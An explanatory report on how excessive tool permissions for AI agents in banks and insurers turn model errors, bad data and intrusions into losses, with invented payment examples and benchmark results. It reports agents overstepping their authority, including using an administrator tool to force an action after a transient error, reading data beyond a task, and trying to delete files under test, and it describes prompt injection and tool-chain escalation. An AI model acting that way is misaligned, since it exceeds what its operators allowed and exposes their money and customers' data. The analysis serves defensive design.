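# How excessive tool permissions for AI agents can enlarge model errors, bad data and cyber intrusions in financial institutions

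## AI agents, tools and permissions in financial institutions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, such as those that query a database or send a payment instruction. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms have begun to use agents in fraud detection, market research and routine operations. To use an agent for this work, a firm must give it access to internal systems. An agent has excessive permissions when its access goes beyond what its approved task requires. Excessive permissions matter because an agent can act on a mistake, a false record or an intruder's instruction within seconds, and some actions in finance move money that the firm cannot easily recover.

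Computer security has long had the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Banks have long had one employee prepare a payment and another release it. AI agents raise new questions about how much access to grant and who must approve an action, because a language model chooses each next action while the work is under way. Financial firms have published little about how their agents fail in live use, so most of the measured evidence comes from simulations and from incidents that occurred outside finance or before AI agents existed.

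### The agent loop

In an invented example, a bank owes a cleaning contractor £18,400, and a member of staff gives the bank's payment-operations agent the goal of preparing payment for every supplier invoice due this week. The software around the model sends it that goal and a description of each available tool. The model returns a short plan and a tool call, which is a line of structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs. This call requests the first invoice. The model cannot open the invoice itself, so an ordinary program reads the call, runs the function and sends the invoice's text back to the model.

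The model now has the supplier's name, the amount and an account number. It next queries the ledger for the matching purchase order and the bank details on file. The ledger returns an unpaid order for £18,400 and the same account number, so the model calls the payment tool, which creates a draft payment and returns a reference. The agent then moves to the next invoice. If the account numbers had differed, the model might have searched for a second supplier record, flagged the invoice to staff or drafted the payment anyway. The main difference from the scripts that banks have used for decades is that no programmer fixed that choice in advance.

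The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the same loop in its definition of an agentic system, which breaks an objective into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. Because each result feeds the next call, a wrong figure from an invoice can pass through the ledger check and into the payment. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published this text in June as a draft for consultation.

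### Permissions, tokens and identities

A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. A permission specifies what the agent's identity may do with that tool, on which data, up to what amount and for how long. For the payment tool in the example, a complete permission might allow the agent to create draft payments of up to £25,000 each to suppliers already on file, until 6 p.m. that day. Anyone who leaves out one of those terms widens the permission, perhaps without noticing.

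An AI agent's identity is the account under which other systems recognise it. The agent usually proves its identity with an access token, a digital credential that lets anyone who holds it use a system with the token's permissions. A system such as a ledger generally cannot detect whether a valid token was sent by the agent or by someone who stole it.

Many AI agents reach tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers a list of functions and runs them on request, so a bank's developers can connect the ledger once and let several agents use it. MCP covers how agents and servers exchange requests, but the bank decides how much of the ledger the server opens to each agent.

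An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, often with some of its own permissions. The payment agent could pass each invoice to a sub-agent that extracts the amount and the account number. That sub-agent only needs to read the invoice, but if it receives the same token as the payment agent, it can also create payments.

An institution also has to choose whether an agent acts under its own identity or an employee's. If the agent has its own identity, the institution can give it fewer permissions than any employee has, and the logs show which actions the agent took. An agent using an employee's identity can do whatever that employee can do, including anything allowed by permissions left over from a previous job, and the logs attribute its actions to the employee, who may never have seen them.

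A separate identity for an agent or tool helps only if its permissions are kept narrow. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to every user's files. When a tool works on behalf of one person, OWASP recommends that it act in that person's context with the minimum access necessary, for example through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

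The FSB's June draft asked firms to give each agent an individual identifier (TechInformed, 2026) and suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". In October, the FSB removed that phrase from its final guidance, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans".

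### Reading, proposing and executing

An agent has roughly three possible levels of access. It can read information, propose an action for someone else to approve, or execute the action itself. The payment agent reads the invoice and the ledger, and proposes a payment by creating a draft. It would execute the payment itself only if it could also release the money.

Read access can cause harm even though it moves no money. The FSB's concerns include agents that fail to recognise sensitive data and so expose customer details or internal communications. Whether an agent only proposes an action or also executes it depends on the system that receives the proposal. If the payment system automatically releases every draft, an agent permitted only to create drafts is in effect making payments.

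The FSB's draft describes an agent that proposes fraud detection rules but does not put them into effect. A large internationally active bank already had AI systems that monitored more than 80 million signals a day across transactions, card and online payments, and customers' activity in its digital channels. Its data science and engineering teams then spent three months building an agent that identifies emerging fraud and scam patterns. The agent runs continuously, assesses how severe a suspicious pattern is, analyses the context and drafts a detection rule to intercept it. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

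According to the FSB, the agent has helped write or revise three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB also credits it with helping to reduce fraud losses, which were more than a fifth lower in the first half of financial year 2026 than a year earlier. This is a before-and-after comparison at a single bank, so other changes over the year may account for part of the fall. The FSB doesn't report how many rules analysts rejected or corrected, which would better show how much the approval step contributes. Approval matters a good deal here because a faulty rule, once approved, applies to every payment that matches it.

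A large insurer in the same draft divides the work in a similar way, although the FSB does not call the insurer's system an agent. Front-line staff email about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on whether the insurer would cover a client. The system analyses each email and drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take one to three business days. The underwriting team still reviews the assessment.

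### Where financial firms use agents

The most widely quoted adoption figure comes from the Cambridge report's survey, in which 52% of financial firms said they were adopting agentic AI. The 52% consists of 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had reached the more mature stages the survey labels "scaling" and "transforming". NVIDIA's 2026 industry survey, which the Cambridge report cites, similarly found that 42% of institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production.

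In the survey, 57% of financial technology companies were adopting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Most of the gap was in pilots (33% against 24%), while deployment rates were similar (25% against 23%). Adoption was also higher at firms with 50 or more employees than at smaller ones (57% against 47%), which the researchers think may be because agents take resources to develop and manage. Among the central banks and other regulators surveyed, 28% were adopting agentic AI.

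The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected these figures from 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that institutions more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. Smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample, so the results may not represent the largest banks well. The adoption stages measure how far a firm has got with agents in general, so firms can count as "scaling" whether their agents summarise research or send payments.

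Evidence on what agents are allowed to do is more scattered, but it suggests that institutions are cautious. One example in the FSB's draft describes an institution that is starting to use agents for simple operational tasks. It keeps them away from financial accounts, customers and areas with legal or regulatory requirements. Staff repeat the same tests at different times to look for changes in performance. They also try to get the agent to take forbidden actions, such as trying to access financial accounts.

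Firms show the same restraint in trading. In June 2026 the FSB found little evidence that they were using generative AI (models that produce new text, code or images) for fully autonomous trading. It based this on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body led by market participants. Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026) summarises the review as finding that AI has become more embedded in trading processes but does not yet operate autonomously in market-facing environments.

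Some large banks and broker-dealers have given traders research agents that compare hedging strategies using several sources of live market data. Others are exploring agents that scan the news, generate a trading signal and prepare the instructions for a trade. With one more permission, such an agent could also place the trade.

The technology for that last step exists. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a test in which agents built on leading language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, traded autonomously in live foreign exchange markets for six weeks. The test was a university benchmark and offers little evidence of how a bank would supervise such an agent, but it suggests that autonomous trading at financial firms is limited more by what the firms permit than by what the software can do.

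### Excessive permission and the faults it enlarges

An excessive permission is any permission the agent holds that its approved task does not require. The test is the task, so the same access can be proper for one agent and excessive for another. For the invented payment agent, whose task ends with a draft, the comparison might look like this:

| Access | What the task requires | Excessive version |
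|---|---|---|
| Invoice store | Read this week's supplier invoices | Read, edit and delete any document |
| Ledger | Read orders and suppliers' bank details | Change suppliers' bank details |
| Payment system | Create drafts of up to £25,000 | Create and release payments of any size |
| Access token | Expires this evening | Works until someone cancels it |

The right-hand column enlarges the agent's reach, meaning the set of accounts, records, systems and counterparties that its actions can affect.

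OWASP uses the broader term "excessive agency" and traces it to three root causes. Excessive functionality means a tool has functions the task does not need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions, in OWASP's narrower sense, means a tool has more access than it needs to the systems behind it. A tool for reading data may connect to a database through an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval.

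A tool's functionality is easy to confuse with its permissions, but the two can differ. If the payment agent's ledger tool includes an edit function but the ledger blocks edits from that agent's identity, the call fails. If the tool has no edit function but connects under an identity that can edit, it is safe only until someone finds a way to send another command through it.

An agent that pays invoices autonomously can cause a serious loss even if it has no excessive permissions, because its approved task requires it to release money. Limiting its access to what the task needs cannot prevent that loss, so firms also need spending limits and approvals.

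Security practitioners moved excessive agency up from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Losses start with one of three kinds of fault. In a model error, the model misinterprets its input or instructions, or picks the wrong action, without outside interference. With false data, the model may reason correctly from a wrong price, customer file or other data feed, meaning any stream of information an agent relies on. In an intrusion, an attacker gains control of the agent or its credentials, for instance through prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where the model will read it so that the model follows the text's instructions instead of its operator's.

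Permissions rarely cause these faults, but they determine what a fault can do. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The hidden instructions are the fault, but they lead to a leak only because the assistant can send mail as well as read it. A tool that could only read mail, a token limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented the leak, even if the model were fully deceived.

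The same holds for an accidental error. Suppose the payment agent misreads the contractor's invoice as £184,000. If it has only read access, it puts the wrong amount in a summary. If it can also create drafts of up to £25,000, the payment system rejects the draft. With the access in the right-hand column of the table, it could send the contractor ten times what the bank owes, and the bank would have to ask the contractor to return the excess.

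## How permissions set the size of a loss

The misread invoice would cost the bank one bad payment, but an agent that pays thousands of invoices a day can repeat the mistake until someone stops it. The loss therefore also depends on how fast the agent works, how long it runs and how much money it can reach. A short formula, devised for this report, combines these quantities. All figures in the two worked cases are invented.

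loss = min(r × T × v, B) × (1 − q)

The product r × T × v is the number of harmful actions per minute (r), times the minutes until the agent stops (T), times the value of each action (v). The agent cannot lose more than B, the total value it can reach, so "min" takes the smaller amount. The firm then recovers a share q of the money and loses the rest.

| Term | Meaning | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
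| r | Harmful actions per minute | Rate limits, approvals, checks that reject a bad payment before release |
| T | Minutes until the agent stops | Monitoring, stop controls, the expiry time of the access token |
| v | Value per harmful action | The limit on each payment |
| B | Total value within reach | Which accounts the agent can pay from, whom it can pay, daily caps |
| q | Share recovered | Which payment methods the agent can use, delays before release, who received the money |

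Halving r, T or v halves the loss if r × T × v is below B. Once the product exceeds B, the loss stays at B, so stopping the agent a little sooner doesn't reduce it.

### A worked error

Suppose a bank's agent can release supplier payments without approval. It makes 30 payments a minute, averaging £2,000, and the payment system rejects any payment above £50,000. The model then starts to confuse suppliers with similar names, and 5% of payments go to the wrong supplier. The 5% is the error rate for completed payments, even if it results from smaller errors over many steps.

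The agent now makes 1.5 wrong payments a minute. Staff notice after 240 minutes, when it has made 360 wrong payments worth £720,000. If the bank recovers 60% of the money, it loses £288,000.

Halting the agent after 10 minutes would have cut the gross loss from £720,000 to £30,000. To reduce its net loss to £30,000 through recovery alone, the bank would have to get back about 96% of the money.

Halting the agent early depends on someone noticing its errors, which are hard to spot. In the first 10 minutes the agent makes 300 payments, and 15 are wrong, all for ordinary amounts to suppliers the bank already knows. The FSB's June draft warns that detecting an agent's erroneous actions in real time can be very difficult, and that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions is impractical as their use grows.

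A cap on the agent's total daily payments would not help much either. The agent pays out £14.4 million over the 240 minutes, nearly all of it correctly. The bank would have to set the cap above that amount to avoid leaving suppliers unpaid, and a cap that high would not stop the £720,000 of errors.

### A worked intrusion

If an attacker takes control of the same agent, every payment is harmful, so r rises from 1.5 to 30 a minute. The attacker also chooses the amounts, so v rises from the £2,000 average to the £50,000 limit. The bank's loss rises from £3,000 a minute under the error to £1.5 million a minute under the attack, or £15 million in 10 minutes.

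The £50,000 limit is 25 times the average payment, which multiplies the possible loss by 25. The bank may have chosen that limit so that the agent could pay an occasional large invoice. The extra headroom causes no loss on an ordinary day, so staff have little reason to question it. If the bank lowered the limit to £5,000 and had staff release anything larger, it would lose £1.5 million in the same 10 minutes. Staff would have more work, and suppliers with large invoices would face some delay.

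A cap on payments to new payees does more to limit the loss. Suppose the agent can send at most £500,000 a day to payees the bank has not paid before. The attacker, sending money to a new account, reaches the cap with ten payments in 20 seconds, and the payment system rejects the rest. The gross loss is then £500,000 whether staff halt the agent after one minute or ten. Without the cap, staff would have to halt the agent within 20 seconds to keep the loss to £500,000.

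The cap resets each day, so an intrusion that runs unnoticed for three days could still cost £1.5 million. The bank would probably also recover less than it did after the error, because a thief, unlike a supplier with a continuing relationship, has no reason to return the money.

The same cap does not reduce the loss from the error. The wrong payments all went to known suppliers, so the cap never applies and the gross loss remains £720,000. A bank that tested its limits only against theft might conclude that the agent could lose at most £500,000 a day, and then lose more than that to a mistake in a single morning. Banks therefore have to check each limit against both theft and error.

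### How permissions combine

The cap on new payees also fails if an attacker can make a new payee look like an old one. Suppose the agent also has permission to edit suppliers' bank details in the ledger. The attacker has the agent replace a known supplier's account number with the attacker's own and then pay that supplier. If the payment system identifies payees by their supplier record, the cap does not apply, and the loss over 10 minutes returns to £15 million.

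The danger comes from an agent holding both the permission to edit bank details and the permission to make payments. Someone reviewing them separately might rate the first as a minor clerical function, since it moves no money by itself, and the second as safe because of the cap.

Data can leak the same way, as it did through the email assistant that could read and send messages. One team might let an agent read customer records to answer questions, and another might let it send outside email to confirm appointments. Neither team might consider that the agent could now email the records to a stranger.

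Members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) wrote the *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks and mitigations for financial services. One entry, *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, describes "tool chain privilege escalation", in which an agent makes several calls, each authorised, that together achieve something the individual authorisations should not allow.

FINOS gives the example of a risk assessment agent that combines several read-only interfaces and gathers information that enables an unauthorised decision, or brings together data that the firm meant to keep apart. An insurer might let an agent look up claims by policy number through one interface and names by policy number through another. Neither interface shows who made which claim, but the agent can work it out by matching the policy numbers. Making every tool read-only would therefore protect the insurer's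 money but not its customers' privacy.

An attacker can also choose which tools an agent combines. A related FINOS entry, *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, describes malicious inputs that lead an agent to select inappropriate tools or make a dangerous sequence of calls. Both entries present scenarios without incident counts, so they support the mechanism but do not show how often it causes losses at financial firms.

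Combinations of tools are hard to review because their number grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs, and an agent with 20 has 190, not counting longer sequences or the order of the calls. Most pairs are harmless, but a firm that approves tools one at a time never reviews the pairs, even though the risk of adding a tool depends on what the agent can already do. An email tool adds little risk to an agent that reads public market news but a lot to one that reads customer files.

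The same leak can occur when the tools are split between two agents. If one agent can save customer records to a shared folder and another can email files from that folder, the records can be emailed out of the bank even though neither agent has both permissions. The FSB's draft warns that several agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even when they are not colluding.

### Minor tasks and wide access

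The FSB's draft distinguishes between the "materiality" and the "risk" of an AI use, which firms may otherwise confuse. Materiality is the importance of the use to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its main legal obligations, while risk refers to the attributes that could harm the firm or its customers. Firms commonly decide how closely to supervise a system by how important its work is, which can be misleading for AI agents.

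According to the draft, even on a task of low materiality, an agent may still have access to technology systems or a large amount of sensitive data, and could do significant harm if it acted outside its limits, by accident or on purpose.

A hypothetical agent books meeting rooms at an investment bank. If it stopped working for a week, staff would book rooms themselves. But its developers connected it through an account that can read every employee's calendar and email, because that was the quickest way to find free times. An intruder who controlled the agent could therefore read about mergers that the bank's clients have not announced. A second agent does far more important work, preparing the bank's daily estimate of how much cash it needs. If that agent can read only four tables and write one figure, which the treasury staff check, an intruder would gain much less from controlling it.

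The importance of a task affects how willing staff are to stop the agent, even though it is not a term in the loss formula. Staff can shut down the room-booking agent without much thought, but halting a payments agent leaves suppliers waiting, so they may hesitate while they check whether an alarm is real. Those minutes add to T.

Firms often pilot AI in non-critical operations and move it into critical ones as they gain confidence, according to the FSB's draft. Starting with non-critical work limits the damage if an agent does its job badly, but it offers little protection if the agent has wide access from the first day.

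The draft therefore lists the extent of an agent's access to systems and sensitive data, and the scope of its actions, among the things firms assess. Firms assess the risk both before controls ("inherent" risk) and after them ("residual" risk). In the worked intrusion, the inherent loss over 10 minutes is £15 million and the residual loss is £500,000. The residual figure applies only while the cap is effective, so a bank that later lets the agent edit bank details needs to reassess the risk.

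A case study in the FSB's final report of October provides some evidence that agents will try to go beyond their task. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts that, during testing at a large life insurance company, AI agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they had no authority to use, and one tried to delete data files. These were tests rather than losses, but an agent whose identity has no permission to delete files could not complete such a deletion, however important its task.

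The final report also tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune. If the investment bank based those triggers on each task's importance, the room-booking agent might never need approval.

### Losses the formula leaves out

The formula estimates the size of a loss once a fault has occurred. It does not estimate how often faults occur, so a bank cannot use it alone to decide which control is worth the cost.

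The formula also treats its terms as independent, although some affect others. Money is usually easier to recover before the recipient has spent it or passed it on, so a shorter T tends to raise q. In the worked example of an error, the bank might recover more than 60% if it caught the mistake within 10 minutes, in which case the formula would understate the benefit of stopping early.

Data leaks do not fit the formula, because customer records have no fixed price and a bank cannot take back a copy that a stranger has read. Stopping the agent prevents further leaks but does not end the harm from the first one.

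The bank can also remain legally liable after it gets the money back. If it recovered every misdirected payment, q would be 1 and the calculated loss would be zero. But it might still have broken rules on who must approve a payment, and it might owe compensation to a supplier that went unpaid. FINOS lists regulatory violations and harm to customers as separate consequences when an agent bypasses an approval step.

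Losses from damaged confidence are even harder to limit. Customers who hear that a bank's agent sent £720,000 to the wrong companies may move their savings elsewhere, and limits on the agent's payments do not restrict how many customers leave. Their withdrawals could be much larger than the original error.

The formula also covers only one agent. If the bank ran ten copies of the payments agent on the same model, all ten could start confusing suppliers on the same morning, and the gross loss would be £7.2 million. If each agent had a £500,000 cap on payments to new payees, an intruder who reached all ten could send £5 million. A single £500,000 cap on their shared account would limit the total to £500,000.

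No single bank can set a cap for the whole market. The FSB's draft warns that when firms rely on the same models, data or infrastructure, they may behave alike and worsen market stress. Trading agents at several firms could respond to the same signal by selling the same asset. Even if each agent stayed within its own limit, their combined sales could push the price down far enough to cause further selling.

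## How agents come to hold and use more access than they need

In the worked example of an intrusion, the size of the loss depended on a payment limit 25 times the average payment and on permission to edit bank details. Someone at the bank had granted both, probably for ordinary reasons.

Apart from this over-granting, an agent may pick a more powerful tool than the job requires. That can happen even if the firm can justify every permission, because an agent may need a powerful tool for one task and then use it for another. A firm can correct over-granting by changing the agent's access, however the model behaves, but the agent's choice among the tools it already has depends on the model.

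### How permissions become too wide

Suppose a bank is setting up an agent to draft supplier payments. The quickest way for the developers to get it an account is to copy the role of a payments clerk. That role covers everything clerks do in a year, including refunds and corrections to supplier records, so the agent inherits permissions for work it will never do.

The developers could instead use a service account, an account for software rather than a person. Several programs often share one, and its permissions then cover what all of them need. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this problem in a live deployment where agents ran identity checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. The access system had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's function. Service accounts with far more access than any single agent needed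 became the default, and access reviews later found permissions that no job role justified. The paper is the builders' own account of one deployment and does not count the excess permissions, but evidence from live financial systems is rare.

The agent also needs an access token. If the token expires every hour, a system has to renew it, and the agent stops if renewal fails. Developers may therefore issue a token that lasts for months. In Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), more than 45% of organisations on one cloud platform had access keys they had not replaced for at least six months.

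Next, the developers connect the agent to other software, which may offer only broad access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe an agent that summarises the open issues in one project on GitHub, a service where developers store code. The agent needs two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. GitHub also offers a newer token that the user can restrict to reading one project, but a bank's older ledger system may have no such option.

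Access tends to grow once an agent is live. Staff might let it issue refunds during a month-end backlog and then forget to withdraw the permission, since nothing breaks if it stays. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, describes the same pattern in tool servers, where developers add permissions for new features and do not remove them when they drop the features. ZioSec's *Response to Consultation*, a security company's submission to the FSB, adds that a new tool can turn an agent into a different system from the one the firm validated. It also warns that employees can now set up agents with their own credentials without the security team knowing. ZioSec sells agent testing, so it has an interest in firms taking these risks seriously.

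An agent may also hand work to sub-agents. The simplest code gives each sub-agent the parent's token, with all its permissions. To avoid this, the bank needs a system that can issue a narrower token for each task, and someone must decide in advance what access each task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats delegation as a separate level at which a firm has to apply least privilege. Guda and colleagues also point out that when a sub-agent's output influences a credit decision, the audit trail may no longer show clearly who made the decision.

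### Measurements of unused access

Microsoft's 2023 report, based on more than 500 risk assessments covering three large cloud platforms, found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. These identities included employees' accounts and software such as apps and scripts. The software identities outnumbered the human ones by ten to one.

The 1% figure may overstate how much access is unneeded. The platforms had more than 40,000 permissions, and over half of all identities were "super admins" that held every one. An administrator who used 400 different permissions would still have used only 1% of them. The figure also counts permissions that staff keep for emergencies as unused. Microsoft sold software for finding and removing excess permissions, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the gap. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share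 at 2% of 51,000 permissions and classed half of the 51,000 as high-risk.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that automatically test or publish code, and found that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could change the project's code as well as read it. GitHub gave every workflow this access by default. Developers could narrow it with a setting in the workflow's file, but only 900 workflows had the setting, and 62% of those limited access to reading.

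The 99.8% figure therefore mainly measures how rarely people change a default. It may also somewhat overstate the excess access, because the researchers collected projects with workflows that updated them or used GitHub's programming interfaces, and some of those workflows may have needed to make changes.

Neither figure covers banks or AI agents specifically. *SkillScope* (2026) comes closer with a survey of 68,312 published agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, or 9.6%, included actions beyond what the task needed, often by collecting too much data. This rate isn't comparable with the other two because it describes what a skill leads an agent to do, not what the agent's account permits.

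A bank cannot use these numbers to estimate how much unneeded access its own agents have. But the GitHub result suggests that a new agent's default permissions matter a great deal, because most developers will probably not change them.

### Why firms accept wide access

Some excess access comes from giving one agent many kinds of work. Suppose an operations agent handles 12 kinds of request. Every request needs the same two basic permissions, and each kind needs two more of its own. The agent must therefore hold 26 permissions, but any single request uses only four. The other 22 are excessive for that request, even though the bank had a reason to grant each one.

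To grant the four permissions only when a request arrives, the bank would have to know which four the agent will need. This is hard to predict because an agent plans its steps as it works, and an invoice query may turn into a search for a missing contract. *Authorization Architectures* notes that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

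A missing permission is also more noticeable than an unnecessary one. If an agent lacks a permission it needs to make a payment at 2 a.m., the payment waits until someone arrives, and the supplier or the payments team complains. A firm can have the agent ask a person each time it needs more access, but people may approve almost everything to keep work moving. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that the requests interrupted people far more often than they changed the outcome, though it doesn't show that the users were careless, since most of the requests may have been proper.

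### When an agent picks the more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated test called ToolPrivBench to measure how agents choose among tools they already have. Each of its 544 scenarios, which span eight fields of work, gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. A higher-privilege tool might use administrator rights, affect more people, make a lasting change, skip a check or expose more data.

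Each of the six tools can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then discarded cases where a lower-privilege tool could not complete the task or the difference in privilege was unclear. The tool descriptions use neutral wording and do not label any tool as risky.

The agent has up to five turns. Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on its first call and works on the second. Higher-privilege tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege tools.

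The eleven models differed widely:

| Model | Over-privileged runs, all scenarios | Over-privileged runs, business scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 47.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 13.2% |
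| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The rates for all scenarios combine the published results for the five kinds of risk, weighted by the number of scenarios in each. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%.

The test has no separate result for finance because its business category combines finance tasks with e-commerce and general company operations. Most models did about as well in that category as in others. But finance agents may face the choice more often. Yang and colleagues graded 3,600 existing tools by risk and found a higher concentration of high-risk tools in finance than in categories such as music and sport.

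Temporary failures had a large effect. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged runs, 48 followed an error that a retry would have fixed. In 13 of those 48, the model chose a higher-privilege tool after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in the other 35 it did so after trying two. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in the remaining 5 runs.

In one example, an agent running on a small model had to enrol a student in a course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error message saying that the service was temporarily unavailable and that the agent should retry. Instead, the agent used an administrator's tool to force the enrolment through, bypassing the usual constraints. A payment agent that also had administrator access might do the same if the normal payment interface timed out.

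The test's instructions may have encouraged this behaviour, since they told agents they could "try other tools or retry" when a tool failed. A firm could write stricter instructions. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on three small Qwen models. Telling the models to prefer minimal privileges and to retry first reduced over-privileged use, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.

General safety training did not reliably help either. One training method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, not to choose the narrowest tool for a harmless one. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, with little loss of general ability, but Qwen3-8B still used over-privileged tools in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%.

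Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out much of the complexity of live systems. In a bank, the lower-privilege tool may not be able to complete the task, and an agent may have hundreds of tools with overlapping functions.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

The ToolPrivBench results give some support to the view that better models will solve this problem. The two small models at the top of the table overreached in more than half of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.6%. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen3.5-397B is about 50 times larger than Qwen3-8B and still overreached in a third of scenarios. Even at 2.6%, an agent facing 1,000 such choices a day would overreach 26 times, if the rate carried over to live work.

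Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting a routine email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of its tasks, so it may have overstepped less because it did less. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so the shortcuts were rarely necessary. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the models, so these rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

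Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on ToolPrivBench, overstepped in 57% of runs on this test, probably because the two tests measure different behaviour. In ToolPrivBench, an agent chooses between tools that do the same job, while most of the overstepping in the second test came from reading more data than the task allowed. A bank that picked a model on its ToolPrivBench score might therefore get an agent that avoids administrator tools but reads customer files it does not need.

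Larger models do not always choose tools better than smaller ones from the same developer. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on email, e-commerce and file tasks. When choosing tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (47.4% against 56.8%), but GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini (66.6% against 59.3%). Li and colleagues conclude that waiting for the next generation of models will not fix the problem.

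The GPT comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts empty or unreadable answers as failures, and GPT-5.4 gave far more of those. GPT-5.4 made over-privileged choices less often than the smaller model (43.8% against 58.8%). Still, all ten models chose excessive tools in at least 43% of cases. The scoring was strict, since a single unnecessary tool made the whole answer over-privileged.

In recent tests, agents still overstepped their authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gave business tools to agents built on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and about 75% of runs on a subset of tasks were completed safely. In *ScopeBench* (2026), where agents could reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary, eight models crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models of very similar ability crossed it at significantly different rates.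 The researchers describe these results as provisional.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents on shared systems that gave them more access than their assigned work required. Some newer models declined to overstep, but not reliably. No agent overstepped unless the out-of-scope action appeared among its listed options. A more restrained model would still leave the excess permissions in place for an intruder who steals the agent's token and bypasses the model. Narrowing the permissions can help limit both overstepping by the agent and misuse by an intruder.

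## Model errors that become transactions

A model's wrong inference is only text until a tool call sends it to another system, and the ledger or payment system may still reject it. The error becomes a transaction only if every system along the way accepts it, usually because the agent's permissions are broad enough to allow the mistaken action. For example, suppose the hypothetical payment agent can now release payments as well as draft them.

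### From wrong inference to changed record

An agent can misread an instruction. Suppose a member of staff tells it to "clear" a disputed invoice from a contractor, meaning that it should close the dispute in the ledger, but the model takes "clear" to mean "pay". Later checks are unlikely to expose the mistake, because the contractor, the amount and the account number are all genuine. The error becomes a payment because the agent can release money without anyone confirming how it read the instruction. If it could only draft payments, staff would have a chance to notice a payment where they expected a closed dispute.

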